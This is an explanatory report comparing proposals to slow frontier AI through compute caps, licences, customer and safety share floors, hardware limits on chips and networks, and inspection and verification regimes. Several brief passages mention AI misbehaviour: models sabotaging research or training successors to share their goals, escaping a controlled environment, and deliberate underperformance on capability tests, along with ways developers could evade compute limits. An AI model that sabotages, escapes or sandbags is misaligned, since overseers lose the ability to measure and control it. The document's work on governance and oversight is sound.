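### Limits on the speed of data centres

In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and require licences from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. The total cap is the same as Aguirre's, but the speed limit is ten times lower. The largest H100 cluster allowed, with 10,000 chips, would take a little over three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, compared with 116 days for a cluster at Aguirre's speed limit.

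ControlAI's short paper for policymakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes three kinds of licence. Any cloud provider or data centre with more than 10^17 FLOP/s, the speed of about 100 H100s, would need a "compute licence". To keep it, the operator would have to track its hardware and check its customers' identities. A developer would need a separate licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down. A firm that builds a product on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence. The regulator would grant this automatically if the product didn't make the model significantly more capable, so most existing services could probably continue.

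A threshold of 100 H100s is low enough to affect many businesses other than AI companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about the power that 100 H100s need. Only 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. Many of these buildings contain ordinary servers and would not need a licence, but a regulator would first have to find out which ones need one.

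Besides limiting compute, ControlAI's proposed regulator would prohibit certain abilities in models of any size, including escaping from a controlled environment and improving other AI systems. Aguirre has endorsed *A Narrow Path* but thinks it would take more political will and coordination than his own plan, because it puts all development of the most advanced AI under a single international body.

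The group's leaders, Leahy and Alfour, have since argued against a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they write that such a ban would push companies to build abroad or invest in algorithms, which can run on the data centres they already have. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equal to GPT-2 has fallen from about $43,000 to about $73. They prefer international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Countries that build data centres above a certain size would then face export controls.

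### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes rules on how companies use their chips, to limit the experiments that a cap on single models would still allow. It gives the American government four options, starting with a temporary pause during which companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave any spare chips idle. The group regards the pause as a stopgap because it is simple to impose.

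The second option, share floors, would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which it would have to publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything the company does to make its models more capable, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.

The AI Futures Project wants publication because it doesn't think a regulator could reliably distinguish safety research from capability research. Most projects contain some of both, and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. A company that has to publish its code and results has little reason to cheat, because it would be paying for capability research that benefits its competitors. But too much openness would do harm, because a company might not test its best models if it had to reveal how they work, and safety research on other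 models is less useful. The group would therefore let auditors approve exceptions, start the safety floor at about 5%, and raise it to 25% only after the arrangement had been shown to work.

A company could also get around the customer floor by selling computing time to an outside firm, having the firm use it to generate training data, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would give outside auditors nearly as much access as employees to check compliance.

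These floors would slow research substantially at first. The AI Futures Project assumes that some of the published safety work would help capabilities about as much as an extra 5% of compute. Capability research would then have the equivalent of 10% of the company's chips. It has half in Gan's baseline, so the floors would cut its compute to a fifth of the baseline level. The pace of progress would fall to about 45% of its previous level with Gan's exponent of one half, 67% with an exponent of one quarter, and 20% with an exponent of 1.

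But a share floor doesn't stop total compute from growing. A company that buys more chips can use 5% of those for capability research too, so the floors have the same effect as a single cut in compute followed by growth at the old rate. With compute doubling every six months, the floors would lengthen the 18-month stretch in Gan's scenario to about 28 months, compared with 32 for a freeze. The company would start at 45% of the pace it would have had without the floors and reach 80% by the end, because it would have had ten extra months to buy chips. About eight of the ten months of delay would come in the first half of the research.

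The AI Futures Project makes this objection to its own proposal. In its model, a fixed share also adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have the time later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. It therefore proposes letting the government raise the floors as models improve. Auditors would measure the capabilities of unreleased models, perhaps with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and check that companies weren't deliberately making their models underperform on the tests.

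The floors would also allow very large training runs. A company with a million H100s could use 50,000 of them for capability research, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in about 230 days. To add one more chip to that research, it would have to add 14 for customers and five for safety. Companies with many paying customers could therefore do much more capability research than those without.

The third option, which the AI Futures Project presents as an alternative to the floors, would let a company use a model for its own AI research and development only if it had finished training the model at least nine months earlier. The group argues that the public would then probably get new models before the company's own researchers did, and that society would have more time to react. Models would also take longer to become capable of sabotaging research or training their successors to share their goals.

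The rule does not limit chips, and its effect depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one, so the rule barely slows companies down. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, the rule holds them back much more. People who doubt that this will happen might still accept the rule, since they would expect it to make little difference. The hard part is enforcement, because auditors would have to decide when an AI system is helping with AI research rather than doing other work, such as ordinary programming.

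The AI Futures Project likes the fourth option best in principle. Independent assessors would estimate the risk of catastrophe from each company's work, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a limit, such as 1% per month. A company could then go faster by using safer methods, which a compute limit doesn't reward. However, nobody has a reliable way to estimate this risk, and companies would put pressure on the assessors. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a rule that applies equally to everyone.

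Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that governments first define when automated AI research would pose severe risks, then give companies that cross that line incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. This would avoid slowing AI before there is evidence of danger, but it would require tests that detect the danger in time.

The AI Futures Project would wait to impose strict safety floors until AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether to start slowing down aggressively now, but all of them support a trial of moderate limits, such as a safety floor of 5% to 20%.

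### Holding back algorithms or holding back chips

*How to pace the US frontier* covers only the United States. The same group had already published an international plan in July 2026, a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

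Plan A allows data centre construction to continue, so compute keeps growing, and much of the plan is aimed at slowing algorithmic progress. One measure requires companies to publish all their AI research, which makes cheating easier to spot and gives companies less reason to look for better algorithms. Another modifies chips so that they can only run existing models.

In the online discussion that followed, one participant proposed a variant called "Plan A*", which relies mainly on restricting the supply of chips. Governments would heavily limit data centre construction but let algorithmic research continue, expecting a shortage of compute to slow it. The participant thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Someone replied that Plan A* was one of about five plans that could compete with the original.

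Part of the case for Plan A* is that an algorithmic breakthrough would be much more powerful in a world that has kept building data centres than in one with few chips, as another comment in the discussion points out. But a world with more compute can also serve more customers and do more safety research. Plan A's supporters want safety research to get ahead of capabilities, and they see little value in slowing AI for its own sake.

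The growth rates given earlier allow a rough comparison. Freezing training compute would increase the time needed for a tenfold gain in effective compute from about 11 months to 25. If a treaty instead stopped all algorithmic progress but let training compute keep growing fourfold a year, the same gain would take about 20 months. The freeze would slow progress slightly more, and the real difference is probably larger because a shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic research. Neither plan is this simple. Plan A wouldn't stop algorithmic progress completely, and it would also restrict how companies use their chips.

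The estimate of 15 to 30 years is a personal judgement, not based on a published model. In Gan's formula, a freeze lengthens an 18-month stretch to only 32 months. To lengthen it to 15 years with an exponent of one half, governments would have to remove about 97% of the developer's chips and then freeze the rest. With an exponent of 1, a cut of about two thirds would be enough. Some of the 15 to 30 years might come from delays before that stretch begins, but Plan A* would probably need a severe cut in existing compute, as well as a limit on new data centres, to achieve the delay its supporter hopes for.

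Other critics think both versions leave too much research free. One argues that researchers could find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, whatever happens to the large data centres. That critic would limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, almost the opposite of Plan A, which would make companies publish everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, replies that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. To deal with better algorithms, Aguirre would lower the cap, Scher and colleagues would ban the research, and Plan A would make companies publish it.

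### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Number | Who must comply | Could existing services continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | Total compute behind a model; speed of a running system | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | AI developers and operators, first in the United States and then in countries that sign an agreement | Yes, below the caps; the largest might depend on how regulators count users |
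| Scher and colleagues | Training of new models; further training of existing ones; unmonitored chips | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | Developers and chip owners in all member countries, with pressure on countries that don't join | Yes, with inspectors watching larger clusters |
| *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI | Training and computing speed | Ban above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s; licences from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | Developers, cloud providers and data centres | Probably, with licences |
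| Pause, AI Futures Project | All compute not used for outside customers | 100% customer floor | Leading American AI companies | Yes |
| Share floors, AI Futures Project | Share of compute left for capability research | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Leading American AI companies | Yes, probably with more chips than before |
| Model-age rule, AI Futures Project | Use of new models in AI research | At least nine months old | Leading American AI companies | Yes |
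| Plan A, AI Futures Project | Mainly algorithmic progress | Superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040 | American and Chinese companies, and other countries that join | Yes, on a growing supply of chips |
| Plan A* | Supply of chips | No figure; its supporter hopes for 15 to 30 years | Chipmakers and builders of data centres | Yes, but with fewer chips to run them |

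## Can a limit be built into chips and networks?

A limit set in FLOP can slow AI progress only if data centres comply with it. Governments could enforce it with inspectors and penalties, but several of the proposals also rely on the equipment itself. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or of its firmware (the low-level software that controls it), that limits or reports what the chip does.

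Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for governing compute through hardware on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, and speculative. The ratings are based on published literature, not laboratory tests. The mechanisms also differ a lot in whether they can slow capability research without slowing the services people already use, which matters for a speed limit.

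### Slower clocks and less power

Every chip works in time with an internal clock, so a slower clock means fewer operations per second. AI chips normally include circuits that raise and lower the clock speed and voltage to save power, so an operator could slow installed chips today. Because the operator could also speed them up again, a clock limit needs either regular checks or firmware that the owner can't change. A company could also make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

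Electricity use is easier to check because data centres already have power meters, but a power cap reduces computing speed by a smaller proportion than it reduces power. The power a circuit uses for computing is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. If voltage falls in step with clock speed, power falls with the cube of speed, so a chip on half the power runs at 0.5^(1/3), or about 79%, of its original speed. Real chips slow down more than that, because voltage can only fall so far and some parts draw power all the time. Each new generation of more efficient chips can also do more computing under the same cap.

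Both limits slow AI services for customers as well as research. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) looked for ways to slow some kinds of work on a chip more than others. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models, cut one resource at a time to as little as an eighth of normal, and timed two stages of answering a question. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends much of this stage waiting for data from memory.

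Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network to an eighth cut prefill performance by 87%, and slowing the memory clock by the same factor cut decode performance by 68%. Shrinking the L2 cache, a fast memory that the chip's processors share, to an eighth of its size cut prefill performance by 80% and barely affected decode. Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut decode performance by 80% and barely affected prefill. Six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software, mostly slowed far less.

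This selectivity might be useful for a speed limit, because training processes long sequences all at once, as prefill does. A smaller cache might therefore slow training a lot while the chip went on producing answers at nearly full speed, though customers who send long documents would notice the slowdown. Ma and Forzani didn't test training. Their aim was instead to slow down an AI system that had started to misbehave without shutting off the whole chip. The extra circuitry would be tiny, but it would have to go into new chips, and so far it exists only in simulation.

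### Licences that run out

A metered licence works much like a prepaid electricity meter. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which each chip contains thousands of small security blocks. Each block generates a random number and sends it out, and the regulator replies with a message that contains the number and an allowance of computation, signed with a secret key. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. The owner can't reuse an old message because each one must contain a new random number. The block counts down the allowance as the chip works. At zero, it stops the circuitry it guards, and the chip no longer gives correct results. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

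The policy research organisation RAND has described a gentler version, called offline licensing, in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells a product that similarly unlocks processor features on demand.

If the regulator renews the allowance at fixed intervals, the licence becomes a speed limit. An H100 at full speed does about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a weekly allowance of 1.2 × 10^20 would hold it to an average of 20% of full speed. This would slow training much more than decode, the stage in which a model writes its answer. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, report that GPUs such as the H100 use less than 10% of their arithmetic capacity during decode. A chip that only wrote answers would therefore stay within the allowance, and the licence would do little to slow the part of AI agents' research that consists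 of generating text. Processing prompts would use up the allowance faster, and a training run that normally reached half of peak speed would drop to 40% of its usual pace.

An allowance for each chip doesn't cap the total compute behind one model, because thousands of chips may contribute to it. Enforcing that cap would take a secure record of which chips were used for which model. One design adds a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip and can add up the FLOP without double-counting. Its designers haven't shown how much this would slow the chip.

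Ansari says on-chip metering and built-in off-switches need research and development. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia intended them for debugging, and someone with access to the firmware could interfere with them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining FLOP caps, offline licences and fixed groups of chips into a "Compute Pause Button", but acknowledges that some parts are not ready for use, particularly those that require hardware changes.

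A licence lets the regulator reduce the compute allowance as algorithms improve, unlike a limit fixed in the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting a threshold when a new model matches the best earlier one with less compute. But whoever renews the licences could switch off another country's AI by refusing to renew them. Some designs would require approval from several governments. Ansari considers this kind of shared control speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens when one of the governments doesn't respond.

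### Limits on connections

Developers train a large model on many chips at once. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that no GPU can start a new step until all of them have exchanged the results of the last one. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips at a time, and a million tokens of the text it produces take up only a few megabytes. Restricting the connections between groups of chips should therefore slow large training runs with little noticeable effect on customers.

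A limit can be built into chips and networks in two ways. An allow-list, described in Keep the Future Human, lets each chip connect only to specified chips, which caps the size of a cluster. A bandwidth limit allows connections outside a group of chips but keeps them slow. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second for connections outside an approved group, known as a pod.

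The slowdown from such a limit depends heavily on pod size. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each training step produces a two-byte update for each, or 2 terabytes in total. If each pod holds one copy of the model spread over 256 chips, each chip handles about 8 gigabytes of updates. Sending these out for averaging and then passing on the averages takes about 16 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. Over a million steps, the exchanges alone would add about six months. With 32 chips per pod, each chip would handle eight times as much data, and the exchanges would add about four years. Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth would stop the largest training runs while still permitting legitimate scientific computing.

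Connection limits would also not affect most small experiments. Most experiments in Barnett's catalogue of past innovations would have fitted inside a pod of 256 chips, so such limits would probably slow the growth of training runs more than the search for better algorithms.

Aguirre says that current chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of his controls. Ansari is more doubtful and rates bandwidth limits inside the chip as speculative, since no existing chip has one. Ansari rates limits outside the chip as near-term. For instance, an operator could remove cables and switches between groups of installed chips, and an inspector could check that they were gone.

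### Training across many sites

Developers can get around slow connections by exchanging results less often. The computers that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the 16-second exchange above would add less than 1% to the training time, and even the two-minute exchange between pods of 32 chips would add about 5%. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

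The public record of such training is still fairly modest. According to a study that Ansari cites, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest of these is a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter model in Stratechery's explanation, and the study found it unclear whether these methods could keep up with the frontier. The largest companies don't depend on the ordinary internet, however. Google trained Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, across several data centres joined by its own network.

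Training one model across several clusters undermines any cap that applies to each cluster separately. Under a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s per cluster, a company could link ten clusters of 10,000 H100s and train a model at 10^20 FLOP/s, minus the speed lost to slower links between clusters. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud providers so that it looks like a small customer to each. According to a RAND analysis, the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP.

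A law can formally close the gap by counting all the compute behind a model, wherever the chips are, as Aguirre's definition does, but such a law is harder to enforce. Metered licences would still work, because they count operations on each chip regardless of location, but connection limits would lose much of their effect. If training runs keep getting smaller and easier to divide, every limit might eventually become unenforceable. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that each policy may have a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or H100-equivalents below which governments could no longer catch violations.

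### Chips that run models but can't train them

Another approach is to replace general-purpose AI chips with ones useful only for inference. Chipmakers have already begun to specialise for commercial reasons. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, and now uses its own GPUs for prefill and Groq's chips for decode. AMD announced a similar partnership with Cerebras in July 2026.

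These products show that decode can move to specialised hardware, but they weren't meant to prevent training. Prefill still runs on GPUs that can train models, and Cerebras's chips can train them too. Because prefill needs so much arithmetic, a chip that handles both prefill and decode well is likely to be reasonably good at training too.

Export controls offer a partial precedent. Nvidia sold China the H20, a chip that complied with American limits meant to restrict training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes it as well suited to inference. But the H20 isn't strictly an inference-only chip, since a company with enough slower chips can still train a model on them.

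Making a chip that can run only one model is a surer way to prevent training. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1 from the startup Taalas. Taalas permanently etched the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, into the silicon. Nobody can rewrite those parameters, so the chip can't be used to train a new model. It does have some ordinary memory for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour. Taalas says that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and uses about 200 watts.

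At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 such chips. Each new model also requires new chips, a serious drawback while companies replace their best models every few months. AMD nevertheless bought Taalas in August 2026, according to a news report listed in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026).

### The "hardwired" pause

A working paper from early October 2026 proposes a policy based on this kind of chip. More than two dozen people wrote it, including researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to the magazine Nautilus. The United States and China would agree to stop training frontier models for about ten years, and factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips capable of training those models.

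In Holliday's general description, the chips would limit certain operations that training requires and specialise in those needed for inference. Training differs from inference in ways that a chip designer could use. To train a model, a chip has to store the intermediate results of its calculations, work backwards through them to find how each parameter should change, write the new parameters to memory, and exchange updates with other chips. But both jobs consist mostly of the same matrix multiplications, so a designer can't restrict training simply by leaving out the arithmetic it uses.

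In the Mint op-ed *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen say that factories could still make some chips during a pause, such as those with one approved model built in. They argue that a pause would make such chips more profitable, because models would go out of date more slowly. Customers could keep using today's AI, perhaps faster and more cheaply. Scientists who need training-capable chips could use them in internationally governed "scientific preserves" if they declared their work openly.

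The chips that companies already own are a harder problem. Governments would first have to find and register most of them, which Fithian thinks they could do because such expensive equipment leaves manufacturing, sales and tax records. Inspectors would then have to verify that the registered chips weren't training new models. Once enough inference-only chips were available, governments would phase the old ones out. Fithian says OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and argues that work on that scale would be hard to disguise.

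Checking that a chip only runs models, and doesn't train them, is still difficult, as Fithian acknowledges. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that such checks could be trusted to slow training substantially only if they met at least one of three demanding standards. Inspectors could require proof that accounted for more than 95% of a chip's computation. They could wipe its memory every few minutes, which would erase a training run's progress. Or they could recompute its outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data. According to the paper, no known prototype met any of these standards. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if countries didn't trust the checks, they might have to power down their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also end inference services.

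Better algorithms could also shorten the pause. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after ten years a developer could match Astra with about a 59,000th of the compute, or two of today's chips running for the same number of months. At twofold a year, it would take about 100 chips. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have few chips for experiments. But a ten-year pause depends on that slowdown and on removing the old chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday themselves say that how long a pause could last depends on how fast training efficiency improves.

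Another gap is that inference can also make AI more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers get better results from an existing model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or giving it tools and a lasting memory. Very fast single-model chips would make all of this cheaper. The pause would prevent an AI system from training its successor but, like Scher and colleagues' ban, wouldn't stop existing systems from doing research. Holliday suggests that the chips could be limited to models that had passed safety standards, which would help if the standards covered what a model can do when it runs much faster. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that once a dangerous system exists, governments would need to restrict inference, and measures aimed at training would matter less.

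The op-ed also lists political risks. The United States and China might lose patience, and the companies whose models were approved could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Critics of training bans in general also worry about surveillance. The entrepreneur Max Hodak told a panel in November that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). The hardwired plan would need less monitoring than a ban that left training-capable chips in use everywhere, but governments would still have to track nearly all the old chips until they were gone.

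### Readiness and tampering

| Method | What it mainly slows | Effect on existing services | Works on installed chips? | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower clock speed or power | All computing | Slows them too | Yes | Available now | The owner can undo it or buy more chips |
| Smaller or slower cache | Prefill or decode; perhaps training | Depends on the setting | No | Simulated only | Untested on training |
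| Metered licences | Computing above the allowance | Small for written answers, larger for long prompts | Only weakly, through existing counters | Needs research and development | Tampering, and the power of whoever issues licences |
| Allow-lists and bandwidth limits | Large training runs | Small | Yes, by changing the network outside the chip | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Training that rarely exchanges results |
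| Inference-only chips | Training | Small, and some services might speed up | No | One-model chips exist for a small model | Training-capable chips already in use |

Full on-chip metering would be the most precise tool, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, metering would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. By then, according to the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project's members, AI would have automated software engineering. A limit in the next few years would therefore have to rely on clock settings, power, network cables and the cloud providers' existing ability to restrict a customer's chips, though cloud controls don't reach companies that own their data centres.

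Chips with built-in limits would also have to withstand owners' attempts to remove them. Ansari argues that the protection doesn't need to be perfect, and that what it must withstand depends on the attacker. A company trying to avoid a limit would mostly attack software, and chips like the H100 already make this harder by checking that their firmware carries a valid signature. A well-funded criminal group could attack the chip physically, and Ansari doubts that blocks of only 40,000 transistors would have room for adequate defences. A national government could alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory but not, realistically, thousands of them. The greater danger is that it could compromise every chip in a production run by planting a flaw during design or manufacturing.

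Ansari therefore recommends designs that make cheating expensive for companies and leave evidence when a government cheats, as international nuclear safeguards try to do. Today's chips fall short of that. RAND found that the H100's security features, which Nvidia developed to keep cloud customers' data separate, don't protect the chip from physical attack.

Even a perfect mechanism would spread only as fast as companies bought new chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments can accept this, because the share of ungoverned compute falls as new chips enter service. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, chips without the mechanism would make up about a fifth of it after two years and 4% after four. But the millions of old chips would still exist. Restricting the supply of new chips, as Plan A* would do, would also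 slow the replacement of old ones, so chips without the mechanism would remain a large share of the total for much longer.

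## How would a breach be detected and punished?

Until chips can enforce a limit themselves, governments would have to find breaches through records, inspections and intelligence. Factories are the easiest place to start, because so few companies make advanced AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share of one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, at about 90%. Checks get harder as the chips spread out, and it is hardest to establish what an installed chip is doing.

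### From factory to data centre

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would require chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them to register with their governments and accept inspections, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to follow production from the processor and its memory to final assembly. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. One precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, it allowed inspectors to stand at the gates of former missile factories, weigh the vehicles that left and x-ray some of them.

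Inspectors can learn less by looking at a chip than at a missile, so someone also has to measure its speed. According to Astral Codex Ten, American rules from January 2026 that allow certain chip sales to China already require independent laboratories to confirm that the chips are no faster than the maker reports. Multiplying the number of chips produced by the speed of each gives the most computing power that buyers could have received.

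The next check is a register of who owns the chips. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. The country would then hand over a list of locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction, since owners could otherwise report working chips as scrap and take them elsewhere.

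Plan A would also require buyers to get permission before reselling chips. The January rules go some way towards this, because they require chipmakers to check who their customers are and to prove that those customers check their own. But a dishonest buyer can give false answers, so governments also want a way to verify where a chip has gone.

Location verification does this by timing a signal. Modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, by signing a message with a secret key. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with its signed identity. The server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

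maximum distance (km) = 150 × reply time (milliseconds)

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 750 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and leave it in a device in Malaysia, which might be possible because the H100 is weakly protected against physical attack. The method has worked in a demonstration on H100s. However, a chip that doesn't answer may be in China or may just be broken or unplugged, so someone has to check in person.

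Inspectors who visit a site don't need to examine every chip. If an operator has secretly removed 1% of the listed chips, checking 300 randomly chosen serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and tamper-evident seals can show whether anybody moves hardware between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites in the same way, using more than 1,400 cameras.

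Inspectors can't find unlisted chips by checking the list, but those chips still use electricity. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts, so if a site declares 10,000 and draws 15 megawatts, its operator needs to explain the difference. The meter reading is only useful when inspectors know which kind of chips the site uses, because newer chips do more computing with the same power.

### Why use is harder to check than speed

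A data centre can't compute faster than its chips allow, so inspectors can confirm that it complies with a rate cap by counting its chips. They don't need to examine its software or rely on what its operator says about the work.

Counting chips can confirm compliance with a cap on total computation only if the cap is high. Ten thousand H100s perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, so they can't reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in that time. The same chips could pass Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so inspectors enforcing a cap that low have to know what the chips were running.

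| Check | Can it confirm a rate cap? | Can it confirm a total cap on one model? | Can it confirm a rule about use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Yes, for all recorded chips | Only if the owner has too few chips to reach the cap | No |
| Location verification | Partly, by showing whether chips have moved | No | No |
| On-site counts and power meters | Yes, for a declared site | Only if the site is too small to reach the cap | No |
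| Network monitoring | No | Partly, because large training runs exchange a lot of data | Partly, by telling training from inference |
| Rerunning declared work | No | Yes, if the records cover all the chips' time | Partly, by confirming what ran but not why |
| Auditors with employee-level access | Partly, if they learn of hidden chips | Yes | Yes, but the answer depends on judgement |

Rerunning works like a financial audit. The operator records the code, data and results of everything the chips do. Inspectors pick pieces at random, repeat them on hardware they trust and compare the results. If the declared work doesn't account for all the time the chips were running, the operator has left something out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort,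 possibly by installing special-purpose verification hardware in the buildings. This conclusion is more convincing because the report makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. But it is a forecast about equipment that nobody has yet installed at scale, and no known prototype has met the demanding standards for checking inference described in the previous section.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to verification. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has estimated that the first round of verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview. Installing it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

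An accurate record of the computation is not enough to enforce a rule about how compute is used, such as a minimum share for serving customers. Suppose a company's AI agents spend a night rewriting the program that moves data between its chips. The company might sell the new program, use it to answer chatbot questions more cheaply, or use it to speed up the next training run. All of the agents' computation is inference, and an auditor who reran it would get the same program without learning what it was for. The auditor would have to read the agents' instructions, find out where the company used the program, and talk to the staff.

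Scher and colleagues see a similar problem in their own plan, where it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. An auditor who can see enough to check for such research also sees trade secrets and perhaps customers' conversations. A company might show these to its own government's auditors but would be much less willing to show them to a rival country's.

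Employees can supply some of the information missing from the records. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Their draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. The 23 recommendations in a Noahpinion guest post include having Congress protect whistleblowers and make companies report incidents that arise when they automate their own research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models they use only internally. An auditor could compare these reports with what staff say, but the United Nations brief points out that companies' own reports don't replace outside checks.

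### The chips that nobody has counted

These checks cover only chips that inspectors know about. Plan A would have the American and Chinese governments trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each side's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the plan, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from companies like Nvidia and TSMC would help trace many of the rest. No government has tried this, so the estimate is untested.

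The remaining 1.5% is still a large number of chips, though the total is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the world's stock would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, which implies roughly 42 million in December 2026. The table compares the untracked chips with Aguirre's rate cap, equal to 100,000 H100s, and treats each chip in the 20.2 million count as one H100.

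| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 1.5% untracked | Compared with the cap | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.2 million, the count | 300,000 | 3 times | 38 days |
| 42 million, projection for December 2026 | 630,000 | 6 times | 18 days |
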